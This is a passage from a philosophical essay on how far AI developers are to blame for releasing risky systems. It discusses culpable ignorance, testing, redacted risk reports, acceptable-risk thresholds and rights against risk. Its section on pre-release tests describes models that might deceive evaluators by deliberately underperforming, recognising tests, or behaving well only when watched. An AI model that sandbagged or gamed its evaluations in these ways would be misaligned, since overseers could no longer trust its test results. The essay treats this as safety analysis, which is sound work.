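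Trusilo and Danks leave the exact meaning of "reasonable" open. For the skipped test, a calculation can supply part of it. Suppose that the test catches 90 percent of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of aligned ones. Starting from the 2 percent in the company's records, a system that fails the test is about 90 percent likely to be misaligned, and one that passes is only about 0.2 percent likely to be. The company should then hold back a system that fails and fully release one that passes. The chance that the system is aligned and passes is about 97.8 percent, and the chance that it is misaligned and passes anyway is 0.2 percent. Holding back is worth nothing, so the value of testing first is:

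0.978 × 100 + 0.002 × (−10,000) = 77.8

Without the test, the company's best option is restricted release, at 58.6. The test is therefore worth about 19, and the company ought to run it unless the delay would do more harm than that. Anyone could calculate this before knowing the result, using only what the company already had on file. Skipping the test was therefore wrong on the evidence the company had, and a critic doesn't need to appeal to evidence it lacked.

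The executives believe that the risk is nil, so they would get a different answer. If they are certain that the system is aligned, they would expect the test only to cause delay. Judging them by their beliefs alone would excuse them both for releasing the system and for failing to check it, which is a good reason not to judge them that way.

### Blame for not knowing

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it oxygen at too high a concentration. He didn't know of the danger because he had not read the latest issue of his medical journal, which described it. Smith calls the treatment an "unwitting wrongful act" and the earlier failure to read the journal, which left him ignorant, a "benighting act". The doctor does what he thinks best when he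 treats the baby, so if he deserves blame, it must trace back to his failure to read the journal. Smith also asks whether he is then to blame for the injury or only for not reading, since other doctors who skipped the same issue happened to harm nobody.

In the invented company, skipping the test was the benighting act and the release was the unwitting act. The executives can't defend the release by pleading ignorance, since they were ignorant only because they decided to skip the test.

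Gideon Rosen applies tracing of this kind and concludes that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. He argues, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and a paper the following year, that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. That requires the ignorance to have come from an earlier failure to take care for which she is to blame. But she may have thought at the time that she was taking enough care. In that case she failed out of ignorance too, and the search has to go back another step. It can end only at an act she did while judging that, all things considered, she ought not to do it. Rosen thinks we can seldom tell such an act from one in which the person briefly talked herself into believing it was all right.

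His argument is uncomfortable when we apply it to an organisation. The manager who cancelled the test thought the earlier tests were sufficient because a colleague had told her so, and the colleague was following a procedure that everyone considered sound. Perhaps nobody in the chain did anything they believed to be wrong.

Rosen treats moral ignorance like factual ignorance, so his argument may also excuse people who know the danger. Häggström considers it untenable to claim that AI leaders are unaware of the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us", and he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on extinction that year. But a leader may know the risk and still sincerely conclude that going ahead is right. If she is wrong, her mistake is a moral one, and Rosen would excuse it unless it resulted from earlier conduct she knew was wrong.

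William FitzPatrick replied, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), that the search can stop sooner. He argued that ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid it, given her abilities and opportunities, and she failed to do so through vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. This holds even if she never realised she was doing wrong. Rosen could ask whether she is to blame for her vices. Still, FitzPatrick's account is closer to how people judge one another, since few would excuse a surgeon on the grounds that he was too conceited to doubt himself.

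The chain is also likely to be shorter for companies than Rosen's argument suggests. A board that sets a launch date and a testing budget knows it is giving up information to save time. If a tester has objected in writing, the company can't say the question never occurred to it.

### What pre-release tests can show

A duty to test AI systems is of little use if the tests don't reveal much. Häggström raises three objections to the tests that developers run before release. The first is that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation in which a model will be used, and users have kept finding new abilities in models many months after release. The second is that a capable model might deceive its testers, for example by performing worse than it could, so the tests are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. The third is that testing a model requires running it, which is itself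 dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of the first objection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tasks and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged, partly from trends in earlier models, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had faced the same problem in its February 2026 risk report. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that they could not yet automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR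 research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Engineers learn something from testing bridges, even though no finite set of tests covers every condition a bridge will meet. The more specific problem with testing frontier models is that each one may be able to do things the last could not, and test scores are getting too close to the maximum to show it.

Anthropic largely concedes that its models might be deceptive. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. In March, METR (2026) had raised a similar worry about Claude Opus 4.6, that a model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims if it knows it is being watched.

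Testing under these conditions can still provide useful evidence, so Häggström goes too far in calling it "strictly speaking, useless". Suppose that half of all misaligned systems would fool a test and that every aligned system would pass it. If a system has a 2 percent probability of being misaligned before the test, passing lowers that probability to about 1 percent. This is still above the 0.4 percent below which full release became the best option in the invented example. To get below that threshold, the test would have to catch about four in five misaligned systems. A developer who relies on such a test therefore needs some idea of how often it misses misaligned systems. One way to find out is to deliberately train a model to have bad aims and see whether the testers notice. Anthropic's report draws on experience of this kind.

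Anthropic answers the third objection by reviewing a model before its own staff start using it. That helps, but the reviewers must then rely on evidence from training and from earlier models. The objection gained practical support in 2026, when models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. For some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's report treats use inside the company as more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm. If so, moral judgment should sometimes focus on the company's decision to give the model to its own engineers, weeks or months before public release, because that decision carried the greater risk.

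According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. Whether this ignorance was culpable depends on how much effort a routine check would have taken and how soon it would have found the problem. The length of the gap suggests that nobody ran such a check or that the check was poor.

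Outside reviews can correct such mistakes only as far as the reviewers' access allows. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report, so it could expose a weak argument but couldn't show that the report left something out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

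### Findings that the public does not see

A later review by METR had wider access and found a difference between Anthropic's public statements and its private writing about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to notice a danger and respond to it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and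 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A factor of 2 is important because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concludes that the August report understated the acceleration and that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an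 amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic's public statement agreed with its best estimate, and even METR's 1.97 is less than 2, so none of this shows that Anthropic lied. But outsiders would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic thought it might be. If we judge Anthropic's decisions that summer by the evidence, we should use the private version.

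In METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason when the risk is shared, since publishing a faster way to train models could make everyone less safe. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out that the acceleration factor might exceed 2, because a rival couldn't learn from that how to achieve it. Withholding a warning about a hazard is different again, because a rival that hears the warning may avoid the hazard.

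Unlike Smith's doctor, who left himself ignorant, a company that hides a dangerous finding leaves other people ignorant, and they aren't to blame for what they then do. For example, a hospital that installs the system and a regulator that approves it have both acted reasonably on the evidence they had. The company is to blame, and it can't cite the regulator's approval as evidence that the system was safe.

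Showing the evidence to a trusted outsider is a compromise between publishing it and hiding it. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version.

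### The candour problem

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous systems on the same evidence. The head of the first sincerely believes there is no risk of catastrophe. The head of the second publicly puts the risk at 10 percent and releases the system anyway. By the belief-relative standard, the first has done nothing wrong and the second has probably done something terrible.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives a formal definition of responsibility, meant to apply to AI systems as well as people, that leads to the same result. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if she believed, judging by her own probabilities, that she could have avoided that responsibility by acting otherwise. The first head believes that nothing she does affects the risk, so she would not be responsible for a catastrophe even if her system caused one. She would not be blameworthy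 either, because Beckers holds that blameworthiness for an outcome requires responsibility for it. The definition does not excuse the second head, who could have lowered the risk by waiting.

The belief-relative standard penalises the second head for what she believes, not for admitting it. If she believed the risk was 10 percent but denied it, releasing the system would be just as wrong, and she would also be lying. In practice, though, critics have to go by what executives say. An executive who expects her admissions to be used against her has a reason to stop making them, or to avoid estimating the risk in the first place.

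The evidence-relative standard removes most of the unfairness. If the evidence supports a 10 percent risk, both releases were wrong, and the first head also misread the evidence. She may be the more dangerous of the two, because someone who sees no risk will see no reason for safeguards or tests. We usually blame people more for knowingly running a risk, as the second head did, than for failing to notice it. But the first head is no less blameworthy if she missed the risk because she deliberately avoided looking for it.

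Candour also gives regulators and the public a warning they can act on, and it makes ignorance harder to excuse elsewhere. After one developer has published its reasons for fearing a catastrophe, a rival with similar systems can hardly say that the danger was unforeseeable. We can give the second head credit for this and still condemn the release, just as we can thank a driver for admitting that his brakes are faulty and still blame him for driving on.

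How much an admission harms a developer depends partly on what people infer from silence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures "rather alarming", but his view of the company improved moderately because he had already assumed mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. If more readers made that assumption about every developer, including those that publish nothing, admitting mistakes would harm honest developers less.

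### Expert disagreement and the burden of proof

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ so widely that an executive can always find an expert who agrees with her. If she chooses an expert for that reason, she is still failing to investigate the risk.

Suppose one group of experts puts the probability of misalignment in the invented system at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and the company has no reason to prefer either estimate. The average is about 5 percent, far above the 0.4 percent limit for full release. Full release would be the company's best option only if it gave the worried group less than about 3 percent of the weight. When a mistake in one direction is much worse than a mistake in the other, a minority of well-informed pessimists should have a large influence on the decision, even if they are probably wrong.

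The company has to ask whether the experts are well informed. Published estimates usually concern the whole field over several years and can't simply be applied to one release. Experts also read one another's work, so ten who agree may not have formed ten independent opinions. Those outside a company may also lack the most important evidence. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. After seeing Anthropic's data, most of the METR team put the factor at about 2, according to Brinsa, although 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Employees see more than outsiders do, but they have money and reputation at stake, which gives them some reason to understate the danger, so their opinion deserves extra weight when they call it large.

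Where the disagreement can't be resolved, the answer may depend on who has the burden of proof. Häggström places it on developers, who should convincingly demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. One reason is that they choose to create the risk. Another is that they hold most of the evidence and can collect more of it far more easily than anyone else. Requiring them to make a case for safety also gives them a reason to test, because missing evidence counts against them. They would gain by not testing if they could release whatever nobody had shown to be dangerous.

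Taken too literally, the rule would forbid every new system, because nobody can prove that a new system will never cause a disaster. It would also leave out the harm that a delay would do to people. A workable version requires good evidence that the probability of a disaster is below a stated limit, with a stricter limit for a worse outcome. The developer must also say what it would expect to see if it were wrong about this.

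Anthropic already accepts something like this burden, since it argues for the conclusions of its risk reports claim by claim. In the February report, it argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but accepted it because of later evidence. That evidence is reassuring about the models, but it doesn't repair the February argument, because a company can't base its decision to deploy on evidence that nobody had yet.

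## How large a risk the benefits could justify

If a developer has to show that the probability of a disaster is below some limit, somebody has to choose the limit. Zero would be too strict, since almost anything useful endangers someone. A sensible limit depends on what people get in return for the risk.

Häggström asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. If the chance were 10⁻³⁰, you would have no reason to refuse, since ordinary driving is far more dangerous. An AI system offers much more than five saved minutes, but it may also endanger many more than four people.

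### Expected deaths and tiny probabilities

The obvious way to compare such cases is by their expected deaths. Suppose that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he won't condemn the release based on this calculation alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss is a sound way to make decisions.

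The dispute goes back to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth the sacrifices of a religious life. This reasoning lets a large enough prize or loss outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is, and counting future generations makes that problem worse. Häggström cites an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If extinction counts as the loss of all of them, the expected loss from the one-in-a-million release is 10 billion lives. Under larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Crossing a street probably carries at least that much risk of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so by this reasoning nobody could justify crossing one.

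Tiny probabilities are also hard to estimate. When someone calculates a risk of one in a million, the chance that they made a mistake in the calculation is probably higher than that. One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but a society that ignores every one-in-a-million risk might run a million of them, which would give it about a 63 percent chance of disaster.

These problems mostly disappear when the risk is several percent. No plausible cutoff for ignoring small probabilities is as high as 2 percent, and people insure their houses against fires much less likely than that. A 2 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means 160 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Häggström has come to see arguments about the distant future as an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. Estimates of several percent may still be badly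 wrong, but the case for taking them seriously doesn't depend on multiplying a negligible probability by an enormous loss. The main dispute at this level of risk is whether the benefits could be large enough to justify it.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept to continue developing AI. He put his own at 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson argued that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope that AI will save us from them is worth a risk of that size.

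Suppose that other dangers have a 4 percent chance of ending humanity this century, and that advanced AI would halve it. AI would then raise humanity's chance of surviving those dangers from 96 to 98 percent, but humanity would also have to survive the AI. If the AI's own risk were about 2 percent, humanity's overall chance of survival would be the same with or without it. Someone who thinks the other dangers amount to only 0.5 percent couldn't justify a 2 percent risk from AI by its effect on humanity's survival, and would have to appeal to other benefits.

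Aaronson's figure applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against using such a figure as the limit for each new model. If 2 percent is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every competitor's releases too. The chance that at least one of 35 such releases ends in extinction is:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06 percent. Several companies each releasing models a few months apart would soon reach 35 releases.

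The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is only partly true. If the danger came from a single flaw that either all the models had or none did, surviving the first release would be good evidence that the later ones were safe too, and the total risk could stay near 2 percent. But the safety of earlier models is only limited evidence that a more capable one is safe, so Häggström's warning holds for major advances, though not for every minor update. A developer that wants to use a Faust parameter should treat it as a limit on the total risk over the whole course of development and ask how much of that limit a given release would use up.

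Häggström says his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ but far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He doesn't give a specific value.

### The limit for aircraft

Other industries have had to put a number on acceptable failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the standard for aircraft, under which a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. A system that only just met this standard would run continuously for about 2,300 years before its chance of having failed reached 2 percent.

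The comparison is rough. The aviation limit covers one function on one aircraft, so a large fleet will have more failures in total. But a crash kills a few hundred people at most, and the passengers chose to fly. It would be strange to set a looser limit for a system that might kill everyone, unless its benefits were enormously greater.

AI has no equivalent limit. Levy and Perl found no major regulatory framework in Europe, China or the United States that specifies an acceptable level of risk in numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but that threshold doesn't measure how likely a model is to cause harm.

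Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it applies to. Engineers would then test the system statistically to find out whether it meets that limit. This separates a value judgement from a technical one, and stops a developer from choosing its own limit after seeing its results. The statistical part suits their example, a car's braking system, much better than a catastrophe. Showing with 95 percent confidence, by tests alone, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Aircraft makers can meet such a limit because they can check conventional software line by line against its requirements, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. Their tests also rely on failures being natural and random, whereas a misaligned model might behave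 well because it recognised a test.

### The case that delay also kills

A very strict limit on risk can also do harm if it delays something that would save lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most developed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, so the paper shocked some of his readers.

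Bostrom compares the choice to build superintelligence to the one facing a patient with a fatal heart condition, who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

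Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

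(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would still be 33 percent.

But the choice isn't only between now and never, because waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance each year after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in that risk outweighs the lives lost in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to:

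*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *P* is about 19 percent. If it removes half, *P* is about 3.4 percent. Some of the resulting delays are:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
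|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For an initial risk of 10 percent, about the size of Hubinger's estimate, launching immediately is optimal in the model if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the work halves the risk each year, waiting about 19 months is optimal.

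Bostrom then refines the model by giving less weight to years further in the future, supposing that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Together, these changes lengthen the delay from 8 months to about 13 when the initial risk is 20 percent and yearly progress is 10 percent. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In most versions of the model, the best choice is then to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and fully deploying it. In many, it is also best to speed up development to reach that stage sooner.

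The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early to be useful or moving the work to less scrupulous developers. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How much a delay would cost

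Bostrom is right that delay does harm because people die while they wait, but his model overstates that harm. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. The model's rate is too high at the start because most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. If we put the actual rate into his formula and assume that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the risk at which we should launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. We should then wait a few years before launching a system with an initial risk of 10 percent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction doesn't support an indefinite delay.

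Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most about 62 million more deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. The delay would save more existing people than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Safety researchers would need to remove only about a thirteenth of a 10 percent risk in that year, but almost two fifths of a 2 percent risk. If the risk is below 0.8 percent, even removing all of it would not make up for the deaths. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason not to insist on near-perfect safety however long it takes, but it gives little reason to accept a 10 percent risk that another year's work could noticeably reduce.

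Counting future generations changes the result much more. Suppose that we care only about humanity's survival and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it would be best to wait about 29 years, until the risk was just under 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best wait in the same case is 8 months. An earlier paper that also counts future generations, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), still found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even greater risks, which is a reason not to leave the choice to them.

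Even a little concern for future generations can change the answer. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for their successors' sake. With an initial risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, the optimal delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People making this sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

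Oliver Habryka argued in the same discussion that Bostrom's approach would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of morality, but one whose implications are worth working out. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone alive has a good life. That seems right, and Bostrom's results depend on this indifference to extinction.

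Existing people also want more than long and pleasant lives. As Jan Kulveit pointed out, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most people would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1 percent. He is guessing rather than citing a survey, but Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

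The reader who reran the model also noticed that Bostrom's simplest version treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. The reply is fair, but it means a higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

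The models also leave out a middle course, in which ordinary or specialised AI systems speed up medicine without anyone building a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, from whatever source, could make a much longer wait worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. A developer that cites future cures in defence of its next model should therefore explain why the cures depend on that model. If it answers that the release funds later systems that will find them, the danger from those systems belongs in the calculation too.

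### Leaving a margin for error

All these calculations assume that the people making them are competent and honest. In 2024, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposed a principle for people who may be neither. He argued that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the person deciding was confident that they weren't wrong by a factor of ten.

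In the invented example from the earlier sections, with a gain of 100 against a loss of 10,000, full release is better than holding back if the probability of misalignment is below about 1 percent. Saunders's tenfold margin lowers that limit to about 0.1 percent. If the restrictions work, restricted release meets the tenfold margin even at 2 percent, since its expected benefit of 58.8 is almost 300 times its expected harm of 0.2.

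One critic objected that a tenfold margin would cripple many developers, because honest and responsible ones would never conclude that an action with large potential harms met it. This would be a serious drawback if less careful developers carried on regardless. The critic acknowledged that the rule might still be a good one. Saunders conceded that, on reflection, he didn't endorse a tenfold margin for extinction risk. He suggested instead that a developer should be about 95 percent sure of doing more good than harm, after allowing for its own bias, and should still distrust any argument in which the benefits barely outweigh the harms.

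The revised rule makes more sense if it requires confidence in the risk estimate itself. The developer of the invented system would then have to be 95 percent sure that a competent and unbiased assessment would put the probability of misalignment below 1 percent. If the rule instead required only a 95 percent chance that things turn out well, it would allow full release at a 2 percent risk of misalignment, because release would turn out well 98 percent of the time. That reading repeats the mistake of the driver who speeds through a blind intersection because the road is probably clear.

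A margin also protects little against exaggerated benefits. In Bostrom's simplest model, requiring the expected gain in years of life to be ten times the expected loss only lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to 77 percent, because a gain of 1,360 years is large enough to outweigh almost any multiplier. Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence is more useful here than his number, since nobody has such evidence that a launch would let people live for 1,400 years.

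Another participant in the same exchange suggested dropping the number and asking how many well-informed people with no conflict of interest had examined the decision, and how far they agreed that it was better for humanity. A developer can adjust its own estimates until the benefits outweigh the risks, but it would find it harder to get people it doesn't pay to agree. Those people would need to see the evidence behind the developer's decision.

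## Justifying the risk to the people exposed to it

Saunders's margin and Bostrom's models compare total benefits with total harms. Someone endangered by a release could accept that the benefits outweigh the harms and still object that nobody asked her, or that most of the benefit goes to other people. Some philosophers treat her objection as a claim about rights. Others use contractualism, the view that an act is permissible only if the agent can justify it to each person it affects.

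### Whether a risk can wrong someone it doesn't harm

In a standard example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, a man points a revolver with one bullet at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never learns what happened. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith observes that this looks like a violation of the neighbour's rights. A bystander would have been justified in using force to stop the man, the state could punish him, and no amount of pleasure would justify what he did. Yet the neighbour was neither injured nor frightened. The simplest explanation is that we have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

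John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, offers an account of what the neighbour lost. He argues that exposing someone to a risk takes away options that would otherwise have been safe, which leaves her less free to run her own life. Similarly, setting a trap on a path makes the path unsafe even if she never walks down it. A release that might kill everyone is an extreme case because it leaves nobody with a safe option, whereas people who live near a dangerous factory can at least move.

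Sceptics reply that the neighbour lost nothing. The chamber was empty, so the one-in-six chance reflected only an observer's incomplete knowledge, and it is hard to see how that could harm a sleeping man. Likewise, if an AI system is in fact aligned, the sceptics could say that releasing it took nothing from anyone.

Pure risk may not be a harm, but people can wrong us without harming us. Someone who secretly reads your diary and puts it back has wronged you even if nothing comes of it. Similarly, a man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour for fun treats the neighbour's life as something he can gamble with, whether or not the gun fires.

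### The paralysis problem

If imposing any risk on others violates their rights, almost everything we do is wrong. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Martin Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

The right could be limited to risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000, but this faces a difficulty raised in the 1970s by Robert Nozick, whom Stockholm University credits as the first to discuss risk in a theory of moral rights. Suppose the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The risk to his neighbour is now one in 600,000, but he still may not pull the trigger, even if there are enough revolvers to make the risk lower than the risk from toast. Nozick suggested that activities like driving and mining differ because they are useful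 to society and a normal part of life. Smith answers that making toast would be fine even if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a tradition of playing Russian roulette on strangers wouldn't make it acceptable.

The threshold also gives odd results when a risk is spread over many people. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. He shares the pond with one neighbour, who would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. In the river, the chemical would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of harm each. A threshold between those two figures would favour the river, even though the chance that somebody is harmed there is about 63 percent. This problem doesn't arise with extinction, where everyone lives or dies together. A 2 percent risk to each person is then also a 2 percent risk that anybody dies,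 so a developer can't make a large danger look small by spreading it over many people.

McCarthy drops the threshold and accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's rights. He argues that infringing a right is permissible for a good enough reason, as when someone who suddenly falls ill takes a drug from another person's stockpile to save her own life. Critics object that this devalues rights, since a right that can be infringed just to make toast offers little protection.

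Smith prefers to keep the threshold and measure risk differently. A revolver has to stop at some chamber, so if it stops at the loaded one, the neighbour's death needs no special explanation. If he dies because someone made toast, his death does need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against acts that could harm us without anything abnormal happening, however improbable the harm is.

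Smith's distinction is useful for thinking about AI, though he doesn't discuss it. If a company released a superintelligent system without a reliable method of aligning it, nobody would need a special explanation for why it turned out misaligned. According to Hubinger, Anthropic doesn't yet have such a method. If several tested safeguards would all have to fail before anyone came to harm, a catastrophe would be more like the kitchen fire. But explanations can't entirely replace probabilities, because a gun that will almost certainly not fire is still better than one that fires one time in six. Smith accepts that both ways of measuring risk are legitimate.

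The people who impose risks have rights too, as Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights*, and a ban on all risk would leave nobody free to act. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, tries to be fair both to them and to the people they expose to risk by treating risk-taking as an exchange. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to drive in return. On Hansson's view, we may expose a person to a risk if this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This permits making toast, because everyone may do it, but forbids shooting at a neighbour, because the neighbour gains nothing from it.

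Frontier AI has trouble meeting Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders, so they can't be exchanging risks as drivers do with one another. The arrangement might still benefit him if AI brought him cheap medicine he couldn't otherwise get. The developer would then have to show that the farmer himself gains enough to make up for the danger and that the benefits are divided fairly, and a rise in average life expectancy wouldn't establish either point.

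### Consent and its substitutes

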